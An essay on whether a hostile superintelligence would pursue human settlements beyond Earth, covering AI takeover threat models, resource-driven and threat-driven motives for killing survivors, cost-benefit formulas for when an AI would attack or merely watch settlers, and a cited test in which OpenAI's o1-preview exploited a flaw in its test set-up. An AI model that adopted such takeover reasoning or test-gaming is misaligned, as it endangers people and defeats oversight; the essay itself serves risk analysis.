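# Would a hostile superintelligence pursue human survivors in space, and does leaving Earth reduce existential risk?

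## The proposal to escape Earth and the question of pursuit

Advocates of space settlement argue that humanity should found permanent communities beyond Earth so that a catastrophe on Earth would not end the species. These communities could be on a planet or moon, in a built habitat or on a ship. They are meant to protect against existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Familiar examples are asteroid impact, nuclear war and engineered disease. Advocates now add artificial intelligence, but unlike an asteroid, an AI able to defeat everyone on Earth might also be able to follow settlers to Mars.

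Advocates of settling space argue that while everyone lives on one planet, a single event there can kill everyone, whereas a self-sufficient population elsewhere would survive. The best-known advocate is Elon Musk, founder of the rocket company SpaceX, who calls a Mars colony "life insurance of life collectively", according to the Deccan Herald. In a conversation with the financier Larry Fink, transcribed by The Singju Post, he reasoned that consciousness is precarious and delicate because nobody knows of life anywhere else.

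A settlement protects humanity against the loss of Earth only if it is self-sufficient, meaning it can survive and replace everything it needs without supplies from Earth. A base that imports its pumps and medicines would eventually fail once Earth could no longer send them. Musk uses the same standard. Firstpost quotes him as saying that the branching point for human destiny comes when Mars can sustain itself even if the resupply ships stop.

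The protection a settlement offers also depends on whether the risks to it and to Earth are correlated, meaning that a disaster that strikes one is likely to strike the other. Asteroid impacts on two planets are close to independent. The philosopher Toby Ord regards the risk from AI as almost completely correlated between planets, and much of the dispute about pursuit is over whether he is right.

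### The reply that the AI would follow

A superintelligence is an artificial agent, or a group of them, far more capable than humans at nearly every task that matters. It is hostile if its goals conflict with human survival, whether it hates humans, competes with them or is indifferent to them. The objection that such an agent would come after the settlers is now associated with a conversation between Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. The two met in 2012, and accounts of what they said vary.

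*The Control Key* (Isaacson, 2023) draws on Hassabis's recollection of a conversation with Musk in the canteen above SpaceX's assembly lines. Musk explained that rockets to Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and he later put $5 million into DeepMind. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Hassabis agreed that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow humans to Mars and destroy them there too.

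The investor Peter Thiel told a sharper story in a 2025 interview, which Blaze Media's *'There's nowhere to go'* quotes at length. In his account, Hassabis and Musk each claim to be working on the most important project in the world. Hassabis then remarks that his AI will be able to follow Musk to Mars, and Musk goes quiet. Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk got warning AI could destroy Mars colony* (2023), which relies on Business Insider, reports that Hassabis had a different worry, that AI assisting humans would cause a Martian colony to be destroyed.

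Accounts of the exchange agree on Musk's silence but on little else. They differ on whether the warning was that AI is a threat on Earth, that it would follow people into space, or that the settlers' own AI might ruin them. Only the second warning concerns pursuit. Hassabis doesn't explain in any version why a superintelligence would take the trouble to pursue anyone, so the anecdote states the problem well but provides no evidence about the answer.

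Thiel went further and said that by 2024 Musk had stopped believing in Mars as a political project, because he had concluded that the American government and an AI he disliked would follow him there. According to Blaze Media, Thiel based this on a dinner where Thiel talked of leaving the country and Musk answered that there was nowhere to go. Thiel inferred the point about Mars himself, at home, about two hours later.

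### Musk's answer in 2026

On July 25, 2026, Musk replied on X to a critic who had suggested that he overlooked threats from Earth. "I have always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars," he wrote, according to Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog. He claims that distance weakens those dangers.

A Russian-language news item of the following day, *Огромное расстояние до Марса = карантин от пандемии, защита от цифрового вируса* (2026), sets out Musk's reasoning. The journey to Mars takes about six months, which would serve as a long quarantine against a pandemic. A computer virus or an AI attack could travel at the speed of light, but Mars is roughly 4 to 20 light-minutes away, and Musk thinks this delay might give people time to stop it. He claimed only that Mars would reduce the risk considerably. He added that avoiding extinction is not his main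 motive and that exploring space inspires him far more.

Anything with mass takes six months to arrive, which protects against disease because an infection shows itself or burns out on the way. But a ship full of machines can arrive in the same state in which it left. A signal takes minutes, and that delay is unlikely to help, since a warning from Earth travels no faster than an attack sent by signal.

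In December Musk made a more modest proposal, to gather as much human knowledge as possible and store it on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He was speaking to Liel Leibovitz on *God Coded*, a podcast of the American magazine Tablet. According to Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge*, the dangers he had in mind were a great natural disaster, a world war, a thermonuclear war, or a superintelligence that goes rogue and destroys everyone or almost everyone. He put the probability above zero but gave no figure. He drew on the fall of Rome, after which Europe lost engineering skills for, by his estimate, 500 years, and on Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which scholars preserve knowledge on a remote planet to shorten a dark age.

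Antipov (2026), in *Резервная копия цивилизации. Маск предложил сохранить знания человечества за пределами Земли*, adds that Musk fears the next chance to leave Earth would be several thousand years away if civilisation falls first. Musk gave no date or method for his proposed archive of human knowledge beyond Earth, but small precedents exist. The car that SpaceX launched in 2018 carried Asimov's trilogy on a quartz disc, and in February 2024 the non-profit Arch Mission Foundation landed an archive on the Moon.

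The archive proposal, however, suits the Roman case much better than the AI case, because an archive is useful only if people survive to read it. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war. If a superintelligence had killed everyone, nobody would be left to use a library on the Moon. If it had killed almost everyone, the survivors on Earth would have to build rockets to reach the library while the superintelligence was still there.

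Other statements Musk made in 2026 raise doubts about how much distance his plans would provide. In February he put a city on the Moon ahead of one on Mars, with work towards Mars to resume in five to seven years. He wrote that the priority was securing civilisation and that "the Moon is faster", according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. This change may produce a self-sufficient settlement sooner, but it gives up nearly all of the separation his July argument relies on. In October he said that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he remained concerned about its safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). If superintelligence spreads alongside the settlers, their distance from Earth would not separate them from it.

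### Four kinds of hostile superintelligence

Whether a superintelligence would pursue human survivors depends on its goals. Pursuit means deliberately trying to find and destroy, capture or disable survivors, as distinct from overrunning them while taking resources. Some agents would pursue survivors as an end in itself, while others would need an instrumental reason, meaning that pursuit would serve some other goal.

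An indifferent superintelligence does not care whether humans survive. Writing about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superintelligence to end humanity, the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd (2025) described such an AI as one that will turn on people "inadvertently or nonchalantly". It kills people the way a new reservoir drowns whatever lived in the valley. Such an agent has no reason to look for survivors on Mars, but it may well have a reason to go there for metal or for room to build, and settlers would be harmed because they live there. It could expand using a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds, so that a single launch leads to many arrivals.

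A competing superintelligence would have an instrumental reason to pursue survivors, who could obstruct its goals by contesting its control of Earth or by building a second superintelligence with different goals. This reason is stronger the more capable the survivors are. A struggling outpost of a few hundred people is less of a threat than an industrial city, but it could grow into one if left alone.

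For a malevolent superintelligence, human death or suffering is a goal in itself. The Irish Times' 2020 interview *Elon Musk* attributes Musk's interest in Mars to the threat of "malevolent robots" or an engineered virus, but a malevolent agent is the worst kind to flee from. Survivors would not be protected by being harmless or living on worthless ground. Only the agent's abilities and what it would have to give up limit the pursuit. The danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe does not depend on such malevolence.

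The remaining kind has limited goals that are soon satisfied. Imagine a system that aims only to finish a certain calculation, and kills everyone on Earth so that nobody can switch it off. Once it finishes, a year later, it has no further use for anything on Mars, and a settlement that its machines have not reached by then is safe. This holds only if every part of the goal can be completed. If the system also aims to guard the answer for ever, or to become ever more certain that the answer is right, its work never ends and it has the same reasons to act as a competing system.

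The boundaries between these kinds are blurry. An indifferent agent becomes a competing one once the settlers can get in its way, and people on Mars who had lost contact with Earth might have no way to tell which kind they faced.

### How far away a refuge could be

Neither a signal nor a machine can reach a refuge faster than light could. The minimum travel times to destinations at very different distances are as follows.

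| Destination | Distance from Earth | One-way light-travel time |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | about 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds |
| Mars | about 55 million to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Neptune | about 4.3 to 4.7 billion km | 4 to 4.3 hours |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | about 40 trillion km | 4.2 years |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | about 24 billion billion km | 2.5 million years |

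Musk's figure of 4 to 20 minutes is rounded from the range of times light takes to travel between Earth and Mars, which changes as the planets orbit the Sun. A ship that makes the trip in six months takes more than ten thousand times as long as light.

The distances in the table differ enormously. Proxima Centauri is about 100,000 times as far away as Mars at its most distant, whereas light can travel between any two points inside Neptune's orbit within hours. A refuge on Mars is therefore a different proposal from a refuge at another star, and SpaceX's announced plans concern only the Moon and Mars. Neither fugitives nor pursuers could travel beyond the affectable universe, the region that something leaving now at up to the speed of light could ever reach, given cosmic expansion. This region extends well beyond Andromeda.

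### What survival depends on

Suppose that a hostile superintelligence has arisen and that the people on Earth have lost. Let S be the chance that humans nevertheless survive in a settlement. It depends on a chain of conditions:

S = E × I × [(1 − p) + p × f]

- E is the chance that a self-sufficient settlement exists in time, before supplies from Earth stop.
- I is the chance that no signal, and no AI already on site, destroys that settlement.
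- p is the chance that the superintelligence's machines come, for the people or for the resources.
- f is the chance that the settlement survives their coming.

The bracket adds the probabilities of the two ways a settlement that has reached this stage can survive. Either the machines never come, with probability 1 − p, or they come and the settlement survives anyway, with probability p × f. It might survive by hiding, fighting or bargaining, or because the machines take what they need and leave. Its chances in a fight depend on whether attacking takes fewer resources than defending (offence-dominant conditions) or more (defence-dominant conditions).

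Each factor is conditional on those before it, so guessing the four numbers separately and multiplying them could give a badly wrong answer. A settlement large enough to do without Earth would probably run on a lot of software, perhaps including advanced AI, so the estimate of I should assume a place like that and not a small base with a few computers. A settlement that had just beaten off an attack by signal would have shown that it could resist, which could raise p for a competing superintelligence. And f applies only to cases in which the machines did come, presumably prepared for that resistance.

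The bracket can also be written as 1 − p × (1 − f), where p × (1 − f) is the whole loss from pursuit or overrunning. If the settlement were certain to survive the arrival of machines, their coming would not affect the bracket, and if it were certain not to survive, the bracket would depend only on the probability that they came. S can never exceed E × I. Proof that no superintelligence would ever chase anyone would raise the bracket to 1, but it would not help a settlement that was never built or that its own computers had already destroyed.

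Because the machines might come in the first year or after ten thousand, p has a definite value only for a stated period, and it can only grow as the period lengthens. If the chance of their coming in any one year were a constant h, the chance of their staying away for t years would be (1 − h) to the power t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows, however small h is. Lasting safety therefore requires either that the yearly chance falls towards zero, as it would with an agent whose goals are complete, or that f stays high through every visit.

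S measures survival after one particular catastrophe, so it does not determine whether settling space lowers existential risk overall. A colony that could not survive a hostile superintelligence might still survive an asteroid impact on Earth. Settling space could also create new dangers, such as war between planets, even if the colony were safe from superintelligence.

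## Whether survivors would be destroyed for their resources

An indifferent superintelligence that always benefits from more matter and energy could destroy a space settlement without looking for it, by spreading outward from Earth. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, makes this argument about people on Earth. He says an AI that neither likes nor dislikes humans would kill them because they are made of, and live among, things it can use.

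Soares argues that the agent would have reason to harvest Earth's biosphere even though, as people often object, the rest of the universe holds far more energy. The agent could mine asteroids and harvest the Sun and the biosphere too, so the biosphere is worth harvesting if it holds more energy than the agent would use to extract it. Soares believes it does. He recalls that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he admits he hasn't checked this for years. The agent could also kill everyone without touching the biosphere, by enclosing the Sun in a Dyson sphere (a shell or swarm of solar collectors), which would cause Earth to freeze.

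The same test applies to a settlement. Its metal, water and sunlight are worth taking if they are worth more than the resources the trip uses, even if there are many untouched asteroids elsewhere. So if an agent's demand for resources has no limit, the probability p that its machines come to the settlement approaches 1 as the period lengthens.

### The Sun's output and a habitat's share of it

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated how much sunlight a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth. He was responding to effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development and often argue that a superintelligence will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

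Sunlight spreads evenly over a sphere around the Sun. At Earth's distance d, that sphere has an area of 4πd², and Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Earth's share of the Sun's output is therefore R²/(4d²). With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, the share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than half a billionth. An agent that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would give up that fraction of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion. In the analogy, Arnault refuses because being able to afford $77 doesn't give him a reason to spend it.

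Human survivors might not be able to trade their work for the sunlight they need. Economists since Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But as Yudkowsky points out, this does not mean that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land or light it uses. For example, horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many owners stopped paying to feed them.

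The argument also depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight. Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect one. If OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He adds that training may produce an agent with a hundred different wants, and that it would seek all the energy if even one of them could always be satisfied a little better with more. He also cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model found its target broken, started a new copy of it through a flaw in the test's set-up, and had that copy print the answer. That incident is evidence of persistence at a set task, but it doesn't show an unlimited desire for energy. The commercial argument seems stronger, since it requires only that somebody eventually build one AI that wants all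 the energy, however many others want little.

The same calculation also works for a habitat of 5 km radius at Earth's distance from the Sun. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives the Sun's power as about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and multiplying each share of the Sun's output by this figure gives that share in watts.

| | Earth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 6,400 km | 5 km |
| Share of the Sun's output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
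| Power intercepted | about 180 million gigawatts | about 110 gigawatts |
| Same share of $170 billion | $77 | 0.005 cents |

Earth's radius is 1,280 times the habitat's, and the light each intercepts is proportional to the square of its radius, so sparing the habitat would mean giving up about 1.6 million times less light than sparing Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so if crops turned 1% of the habitat's light into food, it could still feed around ten million people.

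This changes very little for an agent with no concern for humans, which has no more reason to give away 0.005 cents than $77. The habitat's resources are small, but taking them would still yield more energy than it uses. Accelerating a thousand-tonne machine to 10 km per second takes about 5 × 10¹³ joules, ignoring the losses in any real engine, and the light falling on the habitat delivers that much energy in under eight minutes.

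The sum does matter for timing, because the agent would want the habitat's sunlight only once its swarm of collectors was nearly complete. While most of the Sun's light still escapes into space, a new collector works just as well elsewhere, so the agent gains nothing by pushing the habitat aside.

### Shade, heat and nearby matter

The figure of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ includes only the light that lands on the habitat, but leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere could let far more escape. The Sun appears as a disc from the habitat, and a collector in front of any part of that disc would dim it. A closed shell halfway between the Sun and the habitat would need a hole about 700,000 km across to let full sunlight through, and the hole would have to be almost as large for a 5 km habitat as for Earth. It would release about 5 millionths of the Sun's output, equivalent to roughly $900,000 on Yudkowsky's scale. The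 agent could bring this loss back down by catching the surplus light further out, or by closing the hole and supplying the habitat with power for lamps, but either would require it to do more for the settlers than leave them alone.

A real Dyson sphere would probably consist of many separate satellites at various distances. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) considers a swarm whose satellites avoid collisions but often pass through one another's shadows. Such a swarm blocks a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of the starlight, where τ is the satellites' total cross-section divided by the area of a sphere at their distance. A habitat beyond the swarm would get 37% of its former light when the agent had built enough collectors to cover the sphere once, and 5% when it had built three times as many. The settlers could spread mirrors to gather more light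 or switch to nuclear power, but they would need to act long before the swarm was finished.

A habitat inside the swarm would overheat. The collectors radiate waste heat in every direction, and a closed black shell at Earth's distance from the Sun would settle at about 120 °C. A habitat sheds its own heat by radiating it into cold space, which it cannot do if the whole sky is that hot. Sparing its 110 gigawatts of sunlight would not help. Peters (2025) found in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that, among spheres made of solar cells, only one that extends beyond Earth's orbit could let life on Earth persist, and even that one would warm the planet.

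Peters also worked out a less disruptive design, a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C, but it would use 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon and about a fifth of the mass of Mars. An agent that wanted even a small part of the Sun's output might therefore dismantle whole moons or planets, and settlers on the Moon or Mars would be living on raw material it could use.

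A free-floating habitat is less exposed to this risk. Even if it were a solid ball of rock, it would have only about a hundred-millionth the mass of the silicon in Peters's design. But its inhabitants would need raw materials for repairs, and they would lose their supply if the agent's machines reached the nearest asteroids first.

### Whether the agent would leave and ignore nearby humans

A superintelligence that left Earth for the greater room and energy of space, as some people imagine, might leave people on Earth alone, but it would be moving to where the settlers live. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested in a later discussion of the notes that an AI could avoid destroying Earth by doing more of its growth elsewhere in the solar system. He thought this would delay it by less than three years,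 and probably by less than one. An AI that did this to spare Earth would put extra mines and factories among the settlements.

Such an agent also wouldn't have to leave Earth to spread, because software can send copies of itself to other stars and keep running the factories here. Those factories would speed up its expansion, since the agent has to build its probes from nearby matter. Soares makes this point about the biosphere, arguing that extra energy early on could mean faster probes, which would reach more galaxies before cosmic expansion carries those galaxies out of range. According to Ord, each year of delay shrinks the affectable universe by about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies. An agent that cares most about distant galaxies therefore has a strong reason to use nearby resources first. A later section discusses a theorem on agents and regions of the universe that makes part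 of this argument precise.

An agent could still pass over some settlements. It might be in such a hurry to launch probes that it uses the most accessible material and leaves the rest for later. It might have limited goals and stop before its machines reached the settlement. Or the settlement's site might be so poor in resources and so hard to reach that collecting them is never worthwhile. But an agent with open-ended goals can return for what it left, and material that isn't worth collecting in the first century may be by the tenth.

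### The price of a little kindness

The argument changes if the agent cares even slightly about humans. In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained that Soares had not discussed quantities. Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would therefore matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting the environment or honouring gods that others think do not exist.

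Christiano thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mainly because AIs at war with one another might grab whatever they could, or because a weak AI might kill people to win. He thought it less likely that an AI would care nothing about humans and kill everyone as a side effect of taking resources.

Greenblatt turned this reasoning into estimates, in notes he calls low-effort and very speculative. He supposes that misaligned AIs, which act against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. Keeping humans alive would mainly delay the AIs, because they would have to get people into shelters before their industry boiled the oceans. He expects the delay to be less than a month, and the AIs to lose well under a billionth of the resources they could ever reach. He puts the chance that they have at least a small motive to accept this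 loss at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive fails to save people at about 20%. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that the AIs have such a motive and that it saves people.

After adding the other ways people could die, he estimated that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points. The rest comes from AIs that kill people to win or keep power and AIs that actively want humans dead. He became a little less optimistic in the later discussion, raising the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25% to 35%. He also saw only a 35% chance that an AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to use a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive.

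Much of his remaining hope rests on trade with other civilisations that might offer something in return for human survival. This includes acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had struck a deal. Soares told Christiano that one version of this idea had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. Even if such trade works, the other civilisations might be satisfied with stored copies of human minds, which would do little to help the settlers.

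Readers of Greenblatt's notes also objected that an AI could care a little about humans without giving up any resources for them. One compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches rather than devoting 1% of the pantry to apples. Similarly, an AI that always picks the best use for each galaxy will not save Earth if that means giving up even one galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, which involves making small sacrifices as they arise without comparing them with every other use of the resources. He said people often act this way, and most would not kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy.

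Part of this dispute doesn't apply to a habitat, because sparing one wouldn't mean giving up a galaxy. Its people are already in a shelter, so the agent need not stop to round them up. If losing the habitat's sunlight slowed ten years of construction in proportion, the delay would be under a ten-millionth of a second. An agent that placed some value on the survivors would spare them if it gave up little enough by doing so, even if it valued other things more. But another commenter estimated that matter might one day compute so densely that, by using a hundred times a person's weight for computing instead, an AI could do in one second what all of today's computers would do in about 3 billion years. An agent that valued computation above all would therefore see even a small habitat as a large loss of computing power.

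Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would care about humans in the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they respond to the argument that a little kindness would lead an AI to spare humanity. They mostly expect that an AI would not pick up preferences from whatever its training data mentions, as humans tend to do from their surroundings. If it did acquire a weak liking for humans, its other preferences would distort that liking. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked humans might alter them to suit its own tastes. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or digitise everyone's brain to save matter. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of the many ways an AI could care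 about humans badly.

This argument gives good reason to doubt that a settlement would remain free and flourish, but weaker reason to doubt that its people would survive. Several of their examples leave people alive in a small, controlled world. Soares himself told Christiano that he was not highly confident that humanity would miss out on a small future in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid turned into a computer. Greenblatt thinks it is fairly natural for a mind to respect the wishes of existing beings, since humans do to some extent. A commenter replied that this generalises from a single example. No superintelligence yet exists to test either view, so the percentages on both sides remain guesses about its psychology.

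Settlers face a further difficulty because they would need the agent's kindness only after the people on Earth had lost. If those people are dead, the agent was evidently not kind enough to save them. In Greenblatt's original estimates, the AI has no motive to spare humans in 15% of takeovers, and has a motive that fails in another 17% (20% of the remaining 85%). These figures roughly suggest that if industrial expansion has killed everyone on Earth, there is only about an even chance that the agent cares about humans at all.

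Whether that remaining concern would save a settlement depends on why it failed to save people on Earth. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, and a habitat that caused no delay could survive such an AI. He also considers rival AIs competing in an industrial race. Each could spare the habitat while giving up almost nothing, but the habitat would survive only if all of them did so. The AI might also never get round to such a small priority, as often happens in human organisations, and a small, distant habitat would be even easier to neglect than Earth. Finally, an AI with mild concern for humans might have killed the people on Earth only to win. It could then spare the settlers, unless it saw them as possible rivals.

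## Whether survivors would be attacked as a threat

A superintelligence with no use for a settlement's resources might still want to kill the settlers because they could one day harm it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects that humans whom an AI kept alive and monitored would try to subvert the monitoring, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He adds that an AI would want to stop people from creating other AIs.

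Survivors in space could strike back, for instance by steering asteroids into the agent's factories. They could also spread and claim territory that the agent wants. But the greatest danger to the agent would be a second superintelligence that the survivors might build, since a few thousand settlers could hardly defeat the first one themselves. People would already have built one superintelligence, and settlers with copies of Earth's research would have a head start on building another.

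The settlers would also have a motive to fight. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin responds to Greenblatt's estimates by arguing that humans would fight back against an AI takeover. He therefore thinks an industrial boom is unlikely to kill people passively and by accident, and he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, the settlers would be what remains of one side in a war, and the agent would have good reason to expect them to keep fighting.

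### When an attack is worthwhile

Suppose the agent weighs an attack by its expected costs and benefits. Let L be the value it would lose if the survivors or their successors defeated it, and let q be how much an attack lowers the chance of that loss. C is the cost of the attack, and V is what the survivors are worth to the agent alive. The attack saves q × L on average and uses up C + V, so the agent should attack if

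q × L > C + V

Because q is the survivors' chance of winning if left alone minus their chance after an attack, it depends on how well the attack works. If an attack that some survivors escape cuts their chance from 3 in a million to 1 in a million, q is 2 in a million. If an attack would make the survivors more dangerous, q is negative. V can also be negative, as it is for a malevolent agent. Greenblatt suggests in his notes for Redwood Research that an AI might acquire specific preferences about humans because humans were so prominent in its training. He thinks this is unlikely to be a large factor in whether AIs kill people, but he doesn't dismiss it.

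An agent with open-ended goals might hope to use the whole affectable universe. If the value of that future is 1 and C + V is 10⁻¹², any q above one in a trillion favours attack. That is roughly the chance of tossing forty heads in a row. To show that the settlers were safe from such an agent, someone would have to show that their chance of ever building a dangerous rival was below one in a trillion.

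A loss of 10⁻¹² of the future is also a high estimate for an attack on Mars. Ord estimates that three galaxies are lost for each year of delay, or one part in 5 billion, which implies that the affectable universe holds about 15 billion galaxies. A trillionth of that is about 1.5% of one galaxy, or more than a billion stars if the galaxy is like ours. An attack on Mars would use far less matter than that, so the agent would lose a trillionth of its future only if the attack delayed its expansion by about 44 hours.

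The argument holds even if the agent has no ambitions in other galaxies. The Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years, so an agent that never left the solar system and stopped all other work for a month to attack Mars would give up about one part in 60 billion of the remaining sunlight. It would need only a slightly larger q to justify the attack.

An agent has less reason to attack if its goals are local and soon satisfied. For the system that killed everyone on Earth to finish a year-long calculation, L is the value of finishing, and it falls to zero once the calculation is done. If building an attack force would take machines away from the work and lower the chance of finishing by 1%, the attack is worthwhile only if the settlers would otherwise have more than a 1% chance of stopping the calculation. Settlers who had just lost Earth and were six months' travel away would probably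 pose less danger than that.

The open-ended case depends on the agent acting on very small probabilities, which it might not do. If it took every one-in-a-trillion danger seriously, anyone could manipulate it by inventing dangers, so its designer might have built it to ignore chances below, say, one in a million. That would protect a weak settlement until its chance of becoming a threat rose above the cutoff. Nobody can estimate q to twelve decimal places, and an agent that tried would have to consider many far-fetched possibilities, including some that favour leaving the settlers alone.

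### Cheaper ways to make survivors harmless

Even if an attack is better than doing nothing, it also has to beat the other ways of dealing with the survivors. The agent could watch them, blockade them, disable their computers or capture them. Suppose watching lowers the danger by q′ and costs C′. The agent keeps V if it watches, so killing is better only if

(q − q′) × L > (C − C′) + V

If the survivors had a one in a million chance of winning, and an attack would remove all of that danger while watching them would remove 99.9%, watching would leave a danger of one in a billion. That is still a thousand times the threshold in the open-ended example. The agent in that example would watch the settlers instead of attacking only if watching were almost perfect or it had some other reason to want them alive. Watching would also use resources for as long as the settlement lasted, whereas an attack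 would use them only once.

Alexey Turchin is more hopeful in *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), an essay addressed to AIs. He argues that an AI could prevent the dangers humans pose without killing them, by building infrastructure that no human weapon could harm. This would protect the AI from a counterattack by settlers, but not from a rival superintelligence, whose weapons would not be human ones.

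In space, the milder options may still do serious harm. A blockade would do little to a self-sufficient settlement, but disabling its computers, which probably control the air supply, could kill everyone. Capture would leave people alive but end the settlement as a free society.

An agent could also wait, especially if it cares less about distant losses than near ones. If it discounts the future by 1% a year, a loss a thousand years away counts for about 0.004% of its value. Discounting also shrinks L, since at that rate an endless steady income is worth only about 100 years of it. Such an agent would give the immediate downsides of an attack much more weight relative to what the settlers' descendants might do.

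Whether waiting is wise depends on which side is gaining strength. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one before it becomes too strong. One of his examples is Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. A superintelligence would normally be the rising power. Turchin points out that an AI that had already colonised half the galaxy would have nothing to fear from Earth. It would have nothing to fear from Mars either. A superintelligence would then have most reason to attack soon after its takeover, while it was still vulnerable.

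The exception is a settlement that might suddenly become powerful by building its own superintelligence. Goldstein reports an argument that rational rivals can often adjust their bargains to gradual shifts in power, so sudden shifts are among the most dangerous. The hostile superintelligence would know from its own history how quickly such a shift can happen, so signs of AI research on Mars could lead it to attack rather than wait.

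An attack might also backfire. Suppose ten settlements together have a 1% chance of building a dangerous rival if the agent leaves them alone. If the agent strikes all ten at once, and each strike has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that at least one settlement survives is almost 10%. If survivors who knew they were under attack had a 20% chance of building a rival, the strikes would raise the danger from 1% to about 1.9%. Turchin makes a similar point about Earth, where he thinks any attempt at mass killing would increase resistance and the risk that people switch the AI off. But settlers who had watched Earth die would learn little from an attack, because they would already know what the agent could do unless it had hidden its part in the disaster.

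### Whether the motive would be strange

In 2024 the political scientist Matthew Rendall argued that a superintelligence would probably not bother to hunt isolated settlements. He imagined around ten settlements in the solar system, a few of which cut off all communication with the others. He wrote that humans or a misaligned AI might decide to conquer or wipe out these isolated settlements, but they would need "a strange set of motives". Isolation also removes reasons to fight. He supposed that Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war because they have so little to do with each other, and one theory holds that barriers such as the Amazon have helped keep the peace between South American states.

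A commenter agreed that few misaligned AIs would want to hunt down tiny remnants of humanity, and proposed calling those that did "extinctionist". But if an AI wanted everyone dead, an automated killer probe would be much easier to send across space than a human colony. The commenter also thought that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably do so throughout the solar system, since a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years.

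The commenter then compared the hermits to the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Bay of Bengal. An AI might kill the Sentinelese because it needed all available resources, but that would also give it a reason to destroy a colony on Pluto. Expecting an AI to kill everyone on Earth therefore means accepting a motive that could extend to space. If that motive seems strange, we should also expect some islanders to survive.

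The comparison with the Sentinelese may understate the danger to space settlers. The Sentinelese are safe from their neighbours partly because they have no industry and threaten nobody beyond their shores. A community on Earth can make itself harmless by giving up advanced technology, but settlers on Mars need it to breathe. A self-sufficient settlement must be able to make machines and probably computers, so it will always have some of the means to build a rival superintelligence.

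Rendall is right that an agent with limited goals would need odd motives to pursue hermits. But an agent with open-ended goals would need only an extreme concern for self-protection. It could attack people it had never dealt with because of what their descendants might build.

A stronger agent can attack more easily, so C falls, which makes an attack more likely, but it also has less to fear, so q falls, which makes an attack less likely. People who say a superintelligence would have no need to kill us usually have the fall in q in mind, and people who say it would kill us easily have the fall in C in mind. Neither fact settles whether it would attack, because that depends on which falls further.

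### How fear could cause an attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to show why humans and AIs might attack each other even though both would be better off at peace. Each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans includes shutting down or retraining an AI, and an attack by AIs is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. An attacker would aim to disempower the other side permanently, because a weakened opponent could regroup. The payoffs to each side in the paper's example are as follows.

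| | If the other side attacks | If the other side ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Ignore | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by not attacking. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A side would gain by attacking even if it were sure the other wouldn't, so fear isn't essential to the dilemma.

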